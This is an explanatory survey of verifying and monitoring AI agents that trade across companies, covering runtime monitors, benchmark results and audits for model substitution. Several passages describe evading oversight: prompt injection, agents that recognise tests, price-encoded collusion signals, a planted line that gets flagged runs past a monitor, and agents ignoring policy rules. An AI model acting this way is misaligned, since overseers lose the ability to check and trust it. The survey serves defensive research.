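# Verifying behaviour, securing boundaries, updating trust and tracing data in multi-agent AI systems

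## How agents from different organisations work together, and the four problems this creates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or messages. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can place an order, change a database record or write to a supplier itself. A multi-agent system consists of two or more separately addressable agents whose outputs affect one another. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. A trust domain is the set of systems under one authority for identity, policy and logs, usually those of a single company.

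When agents from different companies exchange work, they cross from one trust domain into another. This creates four unsolved problems: showing that an agent behaves as its operator specified, securing exchanges between organisations that share no authority, updating trust in an agent based on its results, and tracing data through a chain of agents.

An agent's software assembles an input for the model from the operator's standing instructions, the task, the steps so far, notes from memory, and whatever tools and other agents have returned. The model responds with text or a request for an action. The software carries out any requested action, adds the result to the next input, and repeats the process until the task ends. A price list from a database and an instruction from the operator both reach the model as text, so the model must infer from context which parts are instructions. The agent's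 abilities depend on the software around the model. An agent without a payment tool cannot make a payment, even if its input contains an instruction to do so.

### Calling tools and calling other agents

Agents commonly reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic developed in 2024. Without such a standard, developers write a separate adapter for every pairing of model and tool. Under MCP, the owner of a database or service puts a server in front of it, and any agent with an MCP client can call the tools that the server lists. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), servers expose capabilities, clients mediate access, and the model decides when to call. A call is a short structured message containing the tool's name and arguments. For example, it might name a stock-checking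 tool and give a part number and the quantity 500.

The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. Servers no longer hold a session open for each client, and every request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities. When the MCP project announced the release, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a loose measure of use, but by either figure MCP is well established. An MCP tool description tells an agent what the tool does and how to call it but, as Xiong and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that a given call is authorised, safe in context or in line with company policy.

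Developers can use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to let one agent hand work to another. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2026 it joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its internal tools, and A2A the horizontal layer, which connects peer agents. The first stable version of A2A, 1.0, came out in March 2026. By November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1 and version 1.1 was a release candidate, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026).

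A2A is designed so that the calling agent (the client) sees only what the other agent (the remote agent) returns, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Companies want this opacity because it lets them offer an agent to outsiders without exposing how it works, but it also causes much of the difficulty in the rest of the subject.

It is hard to say how many companies already exchange work this way. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) says over 150 organisations back the protocol and reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. However, the foundation is promoting its own project, and organisations can back a standard without using it. The announcement names no supply-chain firm. The deployment it describes most fully is on mobile phones, where Huawei's assistant passes requests to agents inside other companies' apps, including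 Tencent's WeChat. An opinion piece in the trade press, ITWeb's *Why your business should care about AI agents*, suggests less adoption: nearly every organisation its author speaks to is building or evaluating agents, but almost none is building agents that transact across system boundaries.

### A purchase by three firms' agents

In a hypothetical purchase, a manufacturer needs 500 machine parts delivered within ten working days for less than €10,000. The manufacturer operates a buying agent, and a parts broker and a freight carrier each operate an agent of their own. No firm has any authority over the other two.

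1. The manufacturer's agent fetches the broker's Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a standard address on the broker's website. The card lists the tasks the broker's agent offers, where to send requests and how a client must authenticate.
2. The manufacturer's agent authenticates and sends its request: 500 parts, under €10,000, ten working days.
3. The broker's agent opens a task with its own identifier and sets its state to "working". Through MCP it queries the broker's stock system and price lists, and finds the parts at €18.40 each, €9,200 in all.
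4. The broker's agent now becomes a client itself. It reads the carrier's Agent Card and asks for one pallet to go from warehouse to factory. The carrier's agent checks its own schedules, quotes €450 and confirms the booking.
5. The broker's agent returns an order confirmation for €9,650 and sets the task to "completed".

A2A defines the exchange between one client and one remote agent at a time. The purchase therefore consists of two separate conversations, with the broker's agent in both. The manufacturer learns that a carrier is involved only if the broker's agent mentions it.

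| Record | Manufacturer | Broker | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order request and €9,650 confirmation | holds it | holds it | does not see it |
| Broker's stock and price look-ups | does not see them | holds them | does not see them |
| Freight request and €450 quote | does not see them | holds them | holds them |
| Carrier's schedule and pricing look-ups | does not see them | does not see them | holds them |
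| Instructions and model behind each agent | its own only | its own only | its own only |

No firm holds the whole record. The broker sees the most, but it also has the strongest reason to present the order in a good light.

### Four questions about one order

*Did the agent do what it was specified to do?* Suppose the manufacturer asked for new parts from approved makers only. It can confirm from its own log that its agent requested the right quantity and that the total stayed under the limit. It can't confirm that the broker's agent checked who made the parts, because any record of that check would be with the broker. The state "completed" is the broker's agent's report on its own work. Xiong and colleagues accept that opacity suits dealings between companies, but say it makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder. They think production use will need fuller telemetry and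 audit trails than A2A alone guarantees.

The carrier, by contrast, does not know whether the agent may act here, or on whose authority. Valid credentials on a booking request identify the caller, but they do not establish that the broker allowed its agent to commit €450, or that the manufacturer agreed to let the broker pass on its factory address and delivery times. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed Agent Cards, so a client can check cryptographically who published a card, but the signature does not show that the card's description of the agent is true. Permission also has to cover incoming text, because a sentence in the carrier's reply might work as an instruction to the broker's model, an attack known as prompt injection.

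Now suppose the pallet arrives four days late. *Should the manufacturer rely on the broker's agent next time?* The manufacturer dealt only with that agent and will probably trust it less, although the carrier's agent may have promised a date it could not meet. Past results are also an uncertain guide to an agent whose inner workings outsiders cannot see. If the broker replaces the model behind its agent but leaves the card unchanged, the manufacturer will be judging what is in effect a different agent by last month's record.

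The last problem is working out where the price came from. The manufacturer's log records €9,650 with no breakdown. The sum may reflect true costs, the carrier's agent may have misread a tariff, or someone may have tampered with the broker's price list. The broker's agent may also have chosen a total just under €10,000 because the request included that ceiling. The log entry would be the same in every case. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but costlier case. A compromised financial agent at one firm slightly alters a revenue projection, and a trading agent at another firm makes a large trade based on it. Because the two firms keep separate logs, auditors cannot trace the bad trade back to the altered number.

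### What a single operator has that three firms lack

If one company ran all three agents, it would still have to ask these questions, but it would have far more information to answer them with. It would issue every agent's identity, so a booking could include proof of which employee or department was responsible for it. It would write one policy for all three agents and keep every message and tool call in one log, where it could read the €450 quote, the look-up that produced it and the late delivery together.

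In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at Eon, a cloud data company, describes an in-house assistant made up of many specialist agents. About twenty of them run inside one service and need only function calls to communicate. Three had to move out of that service, so Eon uses A2A to communicate with them. A2A has no proper field for the asker's identity, which Eon needs because its answers depend on who is asking. "Active customer", for example, can mean different things to different teams. Replies also didn't include enough information about their origin for a second person to check them, so Eon wrote an extension to the protocol.

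To pass along identity, Eon packed the user and session into an identifier meant for grouping messages, and its remote agent unpacked them. Eon writes, "This works because we own both ends." Neither a broker nor a carrier owns both ends, so the carrier would have to know the broker's private format and trust whatever name it found there. This is one company's experience, but Eon is not a dissatisfied user, since it says it would choose A2A again.

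The same dependence applies to logs. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) fixed the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier from one system to the next. A developer can use the identifier to view a tool call as a single tree, covering the client, the server and whatever the server calls downstream, if someone collects the records from all those systems. Between separate firms, the identifier can be passed on without the records, and Ko and colleagues note that legal and privacy rules may forbid sharing full logs.

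Even a single operator with a complete log can see what a language model read but not which item decided the output. Once the model has processed several inputs together, its internal representations keep no separate tag for each source. The firms could also appoint a shared monitor to collect everyone's records, but the broker would then have to reveal its margins to the monitor. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a review of 197 works, that a local observer may miss behaviour that spans several parties, while a broader one needs stronger assumptions about trust and privacy.

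### Where the research agenda comes from

Researchers began to treat these difficulties as one field in 2023, at a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) set out the field's agenda in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Their central claim is that security in multi-agent systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. They also argue that some harmful coordination may look identical to harmless interaction, even to an observer who sees every message. If so, pooling the three firms' logs would help with many failures but would not expose all of them. They sort the open research problems into environment design, provenance, protocols, monitoring, containment and attribution.

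Ko and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, consider only agents with different owners. They assume by default that only one agent is malicious or corrupted, and they list seven challenges in two groups.

Four of the seven concern behaviour:

- Unvetted dynamic grouping: agents form temporary teams at run time, and a team may include a member that nobody has checked.
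- Collusion control: agents of different owners coordinate in ways that no single operator can fully audit. In one scenario a purchasing agent writes a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45, and the extra zero is a secret signal to another firm's inventory agent to overstate how much stock it needs.
- Conflicting incentives and goals: an agent serves its owner at the expense of the shared task, and no common authority exists to verify identities or restrain it.
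- Distributed self-tuning misalignment: firms share training updates, and a distortion in one firm's data spreads to the others' agents.

The other three concern data:

- Cross-domain provenance obscurity: separate logs hide where a piece of information came from, as with the altered revenue projection.
- Cross-domain context bypass: each answer is harmless alone and the combination is not. A contractor asks one agent for the highest salary in a department and another agent who earns the most there.
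- Cross-domain confidentiality and integrity: encryption that hides data from the agents handling it also prevents them from vouching for the result. A patient could alter a decrypted prescription, and the pharmacy would have no proof of what the agents had produced.

The seven overlap with the four questions but do not match them one to one. Provenance obscurity is nearly the same as the question about the €9,650, while collusion is relevant to all four.

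Both papers describe what could go wrong. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that the structure of these systems makes the threats they describe possible, but that few people have yet observed them in practice. Ko and colleagues offer plausible attack scenarios, and find no earlier work that demonstrates the problem for five of their seven challenges. They also propose a way to measure each challenge, but the problem being measured also makes the measurement difficult. For example, "provenance coverage" is the share of sampled outputs for which a script can rebuild the full path from source to result. To compute it for the purchase, somebody would need to combine the manufacturer's, the broker's and the carrier's logs.

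## Checking an agent's behaviour against a written specification

A specification is a written statement of what an agent must and must not do. For the manufacturer's buying agent, it might include the rule "no payment without an earlier approval of the same order for at least that amount". The manufacturer can check the agent against this rule before deployment, with proofs and tests, or during operation, by examining each action before it takes effect.

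### Proofs and tests before deployment

Model checking is the standard way to prove things about a system with finitely many states. Engineers describe the states and the possible moves between them, and a program such as SPIN or NuSMV searches every reachable state for a violation of the specification. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led there. Suppose a conventional purchasing program stores three yes-or-no facts about an order: whether someone has approved it, paid for it or cancelled it. The order has at most eight states, and the checker can visit them all.

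Nobody has a usable description of this kind for a language model. The model's next action depends on its whole input, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. Nobody knows how to group those inputs into a manageable number of states that reliably predict when the model will request a payment. Engineers can write a simplified description by hand, but a proof then applies only to the simplification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, counts inaccurate formal models among the field's weak points.

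Proofs therefore cover the program around the language model. The engineer assumes that the model may request anything at any time, and proves that the software between the model and the payment tool refuses every request that lacks an approval. The proof still holds if the model is replaced, because it assumes nothing about the model. However, it does not show that the agent does its job, since an agent that never orders anything would also satisfy the payment rule.

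Proofs become harder again when they concern what several agents can bring about together. The manufacturer might want to know whether the broker's and the carrier's agents could always keep the price above €9,000, whatever its own agent did. Logicians call this a strategic property and usually state it in alternating-time temporal logic. If each agent observes only part of the system (imperfect information) and can base its choices on everything it has observed so far (perfect recall), no algorithm can answer every such question correctly, even for systems with finitely many states. Dima and Ţiplea proved this in a 2011 paper by turning the question of whether a Turing machine halts into a question of this type. Perfect recall causes the difficulty because an agent's possible histories have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many strategies to compare. If agents must base their choices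 on their current observation alone, there are finitely many strategies and the problem becomes decidable. Even with perfect recall, proofs about particular systems may still be possible. Real agents have limited memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but the finite problem that remains is far too large to search exhaustively.

Testing requires no description of the model's inner workings, but its result is statistical. Suppose the manufacturer runs its agent on 300 independent test orders and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. An agent that handles 1,000 orders a month could therefore still break the rule about ten times a month. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000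 clean runs. The bound also does not apply to attackers, who search for inputs that cause violations rather than picking them at random.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in deployment. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on chats. The experiment did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the models it used are now more than a year old.

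The bound weakens quickly if agents recognise tests and take more care with them. Suppose the agent did this for 240 of the 300 orders. Only the other 60 runs would then be evidence about deployment, and the upper bound would rise to about 4.9%. The manufacturer would not know which 60 they were. If the agent recognised every test, the 300 clean runs would give no bound.

### How a runtime monitor works

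A runtime monitor is a component outside the model that checks events against a specification and can block them. It does not have to predict what the model will do, because it deals with each action as it comes up:

1. *Event.* The agent's model requests a tool call, and the surrounding software holds the call and notifies the monitor. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, separates such "decision events" from mere observations, which report an action without holding it and so cannot prevent it.
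2. *Extraction of facts.* The monitor converts the call into a standard form, such as pay(71, 9,650) for a payment of €9,650 on order 71. The same payment might arrive through a banking tool or a shell command, and both must produce the same fact.
3. *Temporal formula.* The monitor evaluates the rule on the new fact together with the trace, the time-ordered record of what has happened so far.
4. *Verdict.* The action complies or it doesn't. Some monitors can also return "undecided".
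5. *Intervention.* The software releases the call, blocks it, asks a person, or restores an earlier state and lets the agent plan again.

The payment rule needs a logic that can refer to earlier events and also compare the data in them. Past-time first-order temporal logic does both. In it, the rule is:

□ ∀o ∀x ( pay(o, x) → ∃y ( ◆ approve(o, y) ∧ y ≥ x ) )

The box means "at every point in the trace" and the diamond means "at this or some earlier point". Whenever the agent pays amount x on order o, somebody must already have approved that order for some amount y that is at least x. To apply the rule, the monitor only needs to store the highest approved amount for each order.

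| Step | Fact | Highest approval for that order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve(71, 9,500) | €9,500 | no payment to check |
| 2 | approve(72, 12,000) | €12,000 | no payment to check |
| 3 | pay(71, 9,650) | €9,500 | violation, blocked |
| 4 | approve(71, 10,000) | €10,000 | no payment to check |
| 5 | pay(71, 9,650) | €10,000 | allowed |
| 6 | pay(71, 9,650) | €10,000 | allowed |

At step 3 the trace already contains one approval for order 71 and a different one for more than €9,650. A simpler rule that only required an approval before a payment would have allowed the payment. The same error occurs if the extraction step drops the order number. Ferrando proves the general result that if two histories look identical to a monitor but should receive different verdicts, the monitor cannot give the correct verdict for both.

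The approvals must come from the manufacturer's approval system. If the agent's model writes "the manager has approved this", that sentence is not evidence of approval.

Ferrando also distinguishes attempts from effects, which matters at step 5. The attempt at step 3 belongs in the audit log, but a monitor that treats one forbidden attempt as a permanent violation will also block the valid payment at step 5. A monitor that blocks actions should instead check each pending payment against the events that actually took place.

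Blocking prevents harm only under four conditions, which Ferrando sets out as the premises of a short proof. Every effect must pass through a point where the software can hold it. Checks and effects must happen one at a time, because otherwise two payments could each pass a spending limit that they exceed together. The monitor must reject every unsafe action. Finally, a rejection or a crash of the monitor must stop the action. This last condition fails if an operator lets payments through whenever the monitor times out.

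A duty that concerns the future, such as "Every order confirmation must be followed by a delivery notice", cannot fail while the trace is still growing, because the notice may yet come. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, mark such a duty as "active" and record a failure only if the session ends before it is met. They also separate what the agent guarantees from what it may assume about its surroundings. For example, the buying agent might guarantee to stay within approved amounts on the assumption that the approval service returns valid data. If the service fails, the monitor reports a broken assumption rather than a violation by the agent.

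### AgentSpec, Agent-C and VIGIL

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, is a language for writing rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent proposes a payment (the trigger) and approval is missing (the condition), a rule might block the payment (the response). The AgentSpec results below may understate its performance, because they come from two groups that used it as a baseline for their own systems and supplied its rules themselves.

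Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), intervenes while the model is still writing the tool call. It translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. If the proposed call would break a rule, Agent-C backs up and makes the model choose again, with a penalty on the rejected choice. With open-weight models, it can replace a single argument in the middle of a call. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so their models have to generate a whole new call. After a set number of failures, Agent-C issues a harmless error call.

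Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the specification before Agent-C releases a call, it still does after that call is added. The proof is about the program around the model, and it holds whatever text the model outputs.

They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each group with a written company policy. One baseline was AgentSpec and another was DynaGuard, a language model that judges each action against the policy text. The results for the largest open-weight model they used, Qwen3-32B, were:

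| Guardrail | Retail: followed policy | Retail: completed within policy | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed within policy | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |

The theorem predicts 100% compliance, provided that the formulas match the policy, so this result mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The completion rates are more informative, because a guardrail could reach full compliance by refusing everything. Agent-C more than doubled the retail completion rate compared with no guardrail, although AgentSpec did slightly better on airline tasks. Tasks took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no guardrail.

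Agent-C also helped stronger models. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 24% of 17 retail tasks in which the customer tried to get something forbidden. In one, a customer asked for a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order, and the model tried to issue it even though its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, the model followed the policy every time, and its completion rate on ordinary retail tasks rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

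Two parts of this set-up would be hard to reproduce between firms. Kamath and colleagues added a tool to τ-bench that records a customer's confirmation in the trace, because some rules depend on that confirmation. Agent-C also queries the shop's database during checks, for example to find out which card paid for an order. The manufacturer could query its own records this way but not the broker's.

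*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts from third parties. A language model translates each skill's written rules into a small formal language with six basic patterns, such as "A only after B" and "never A". Ordinary software then uses a solver to decide whether the facts of a run contradict each rule. If they do, the solver identifies the call that caused the conflict.

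They assembled 152 recorded runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without, after a language model had screened candidates and people had labelled them.

| System | Violations detected (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (permission lists for tool calls) | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

These runs suit VIGIL because many of the violations depend on the order of events or on one value passing between steps. On two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, its lead over the next best system was much smaller, at 94.2 against 94.1 and 96.3 against 96.0 on a combined score of precision and recall. Checking a run took 4.4 seconds on average, with 4.1 spent on the translation and 0.27 on the solver. An operator could reuse a translation for later runs. Li and colleagues did not measure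 whether agents still finish their tasks when VIGIL blocks them, so its effect on task completion can't be compared with Agent-C's.

That omission matters because blocking can have serious drawbacks. Dantas and colleagues describe another τ-bench study in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's better results may come from checking every call against the full policy and steering the model towards a permitted alternative. Both results are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues say the 5% finding needs replication, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

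### What a monitor can detect in existing records

The most detailed evidence on formal monitors comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026). Instead of running agents, the study replayed recorded runs from published security benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic. AgentDojo contains office tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in emails or other data. It supplied 6,680 attacked runs by GPT-4o, including 1,931 in which the attack succeeded, and 123 runs without an attack. STAC supplied 483 attacks that chain together individually harmless tool calls.

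Five general rules each required an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC chains. They also flagged 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly as many STAC chains, so the software did not cause the errors.

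No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" in effect means "no payment". A list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where honest customers also transfer money, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, they caught 16.5% and flagged 11.1%. Kekatos and colleagues say that rules this imprecise can select runs for human review but should not block actions automatically.

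They used more specific rules when the record allowed it. One flagged a transfer only if the recipient's account had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the same banking runs, switching from the general payment rule to this one reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% and detection from 79.2% to 70%. The false-alarm figures came from only 25 harmless banking runs, so they repeated the comparison on 700 harmless runs by many models. The specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

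The buying agent could use the same rule to catch a forged invoice, by comparing the account number with the manufacturer's list of suppliers. But an attacker can make their own account appear to be on the list. Kekatos and colleagues edited each flagged run to include one line that presented the attacker's account as an ordinary directory entry. The line only had to get past the monitor, not mislead a language model. With it, 94% of the flagged runs passed in banking, and 99% passed under a similar rule for email recipients.

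They closed this gap by treating an account as known only if it appeared in the result of a look-up the agent itself had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the look-up tool could still succeed. The weak and strong versions of the rule gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so an operator who tests only on such runs cannot tell which version the monitor uses.

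The remaining levels of checking were impossible. None of the 1,545 banking runs they examined for missing fields contained an approval or a timestamp, so they could not evaluate rules about either. They had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly can handle time limits, such as a rule that consent must be no more than 24 hours old. Those logs show what the logic can express, but not how well it works in practice.

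The lack of approvals comes from the benchmarks' design. An AgentDojo run has a single user message, at the start, so no user can approve anything later. In τ-bench, where the policy tells agents to ask before changing a record, the customer gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. In STAC the figure was 0.6%. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust domain.

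Errors in extracting facts also affected the results. An early version recognised approvals by looking for "ack", short for "acknowledge", in tool names. It therefore mistook 595 calls to add or remove users of Slack, the workplace chat service, for approvals, which suppressed every later alarm in those runs. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Under other reasonable ways of classifying tools, the overall AgentDojo detection rate ranged from 69% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 26% to 44%.

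VIGIL did much better on recorded AgentDojo runs by the same version of GPT-4o. It detected 99.3% of violations, and about nine in ten of its alarms were correct. The two studies used different policies and selections of runs, so the gap does not measure the quality of either monitor. However, it suggests how much a reported detection rate depends on the rules and cases researchers choose.

### Errors in the specification and actions outside the record

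In the trace for order 71, the agent paid €9,650 at step 5 and again at step 6. The monitor applied the rule correctly when it allowed both payments, because the rule compares each payment with the approval, not their total. A better rule would limit the total paid on the order. No solver would have found this mistake, because the formula faithfully translates the English sentence. Somebody has to notice that the sentence does not express what the manufacturer wants.

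Specifications in commercial use have similar gaps. Li and colleagues applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills, replacing outside programs with stand-ins so that the agents' actions had no real effects. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, 34 of them for real violations. In some, the agent ignored a clear rule. One Databricks skill requires agents to stop if a command-line program is missing or out of date, but an agent continued after its version check failed. In others, the rules were deficient. Skills from NVIDIA set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs, so an agent kept sending them to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

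Few operators can write temporal logic, so they will probably ask a language model to translate their rules. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the specification for the τ-bench retail policy, and agents performed exactly as well with it as with the handwritten version. Dantas and colleagues report that, on a different benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The τ-bench policy is probably an easy case, because it is short and refers to actions that correspond closely to available tools. A wrong translation is hard to spot, because it can be valid logic and the monitor will enforce it consistently. One of VIGIL's false alarms occurred when an agent moved a single appointment, because the translation of a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar had omitted the word "bulk".

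A duty such as "negotiate fairly" cannot be translated into a formal rule, because no fact in the trace corresponds to fairness. The manufacturer can replace it with duties that a monitor can check, such as never revealing the €10,000 ceiling to the broker, obtaining two quotes before accepting one, and sending at most five counter-offers. An agent could meet all of these and still mislead the broker about a competing offer. Formal monitors are weak at detecting this type of violation, which lies in the meaning of the text. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which most of the unsafe behaviour is of kinds such as leaking private details or giving bad advice, the five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

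Language models can judge meaning, but their verdicts vary and an attacker's text may influence them. A cautious design uses these verdicts but does not treat them as final. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for medical flights that combines checks on location, timing and text. In the paper's example, a form lists "cargo" and only the free-text description mentions ammunition. The monitor's verdicts include degrees of uncertainty, so a component with an uncertain result cannot issue a definite refusal by itself.

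Finally, a monitor can check only the actions that reach it. VIGIL missed a violation in which an agent ran a script that wrote an archive and then deleted the original file without first running the integrity check that the rules required. The trace recorded only the start of the script. Operators can reduce this problem on their own machines by recording what scripts do as well as what agents request.

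They have no such option with another firm's agent. Ferrando's software can hold an outgoing message to a remote agent and record the replies, but it can't control the agent's work in between. The manufacturer's monitor can stop its own agent from sending an order that omits the requirement for approved makers. Only a monitor at the broker could check what the broker's agent does next, and that monitor would enforce the broker's rules.

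## Proving to another organisation which model and instructions were run

Suppose the contract between the manufacturer and the broker names the model behind the broker's agent, fixes its instructions and requires a monitor on every booking. The manufacturer cannot inspect the broker's machine to check that the broker complies. The broker could save money by answering some requests with a smaller model. It could also add an instruction to price each order just under the customer's ceiling, or switch off the monitor when it causes delays.

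The broker may have the same problem with the company that hosts its model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could sell access to the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but serve the 70-billion-parameter version. It could also serve a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision and is cheaper to run. Honest mistakes can have similar effects. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that some vendors' versions of the Kimi K2 model matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of tool calling. They also describe a fault that degraded Anthropic's own service for weeks before the company found it.

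Four methods can provide evidence of what the broker ran:

| Method | What the broker supplies | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Ordinary answers | Whether a batch of answers fits the claimed model |
| Replay | Full inputs, settings and random seed | Whether the same model produces the same answers again |
| Hardware attestation | A report signed by the processor | The signature, and which software the report identifies |
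| Zero-knowledge proof | A mathematical proof with each answer | The proof, without rerunning the model |

### Comparing answers with a reference model

If the claimed model is available to download, an auditor can run a copy and calculate the probability it gives to each token of an answer. Answers from a different model should contain more low-probability tokens.

However, honest providers also differ from one another. They choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), exclude unlikely tokens or add instructions of their own. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, separates these effects by their pattern. An honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution leaves a few answers that look odd at any temperature. Each answer receives the score

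z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability at temperature T. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that surprise if the claimed model had written the token. The auditor finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. A count that is too high compared with batches the auditor generated under 16 to 19 honest configurations indicates substitution.

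An audit takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in charges and two to eight minutes on one GPU. On 26 honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, the study mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B when 10% of the answers came from a substitute:

| Substitute | Detected: up to 30 tokens, fixed settings | Detected: up to 400 tokens, default settings |
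|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

Two earlier tests, calibrated on the same honest configurations, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer setting. *API-TAIL* is therefore a clear improvement, but its 0% detection rate for the older model is a serious gap. Doubling the number of requests did not help, and even when a quarter of the answers came from that model, the audit detected the substitution only 7% of the time. The model was much easier to detect when another provider hosted it.

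This method suits a broker checking its model host better than a manufacturer checking a broker. The auditor needs the model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models, and the full prompt, which in the broker's case contains stock levels and prices that the manufacturer is not supposed to see. An order confirmation is also short, which makes detection harder. *API-TAIL* treats an added system prompt as honest variation, so it is a poor way to find out whether the broker has changed its agent's instructions.

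A dishonest provider can also try to recognise audit questions and use the right model only for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers this evasion among others. An auditor avoids it by checking answers to real requests after the provider has sent them.

### Replaying a sample of answers

For a replay, the broker records the complete input, settings and seed for each answer. The seed is a number the software uses to make its random choices, so the same seed should lead to the same choices. An auditor then runs the same model on the recorded input and compares the results.

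Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, spread this work over several validators:

1. One agent gives the prompt to its model and publishes the output, which the protocol divides into *k* equal segments.
2. Each of *q* validators independently picks *r* segments at random.
3. For each segment, the validator gives an identical model the prompt and all the output before that segment.
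4. The validator generates the segment again and compares it token by token. If anything differs, it can alert the others, who reject the whole output.

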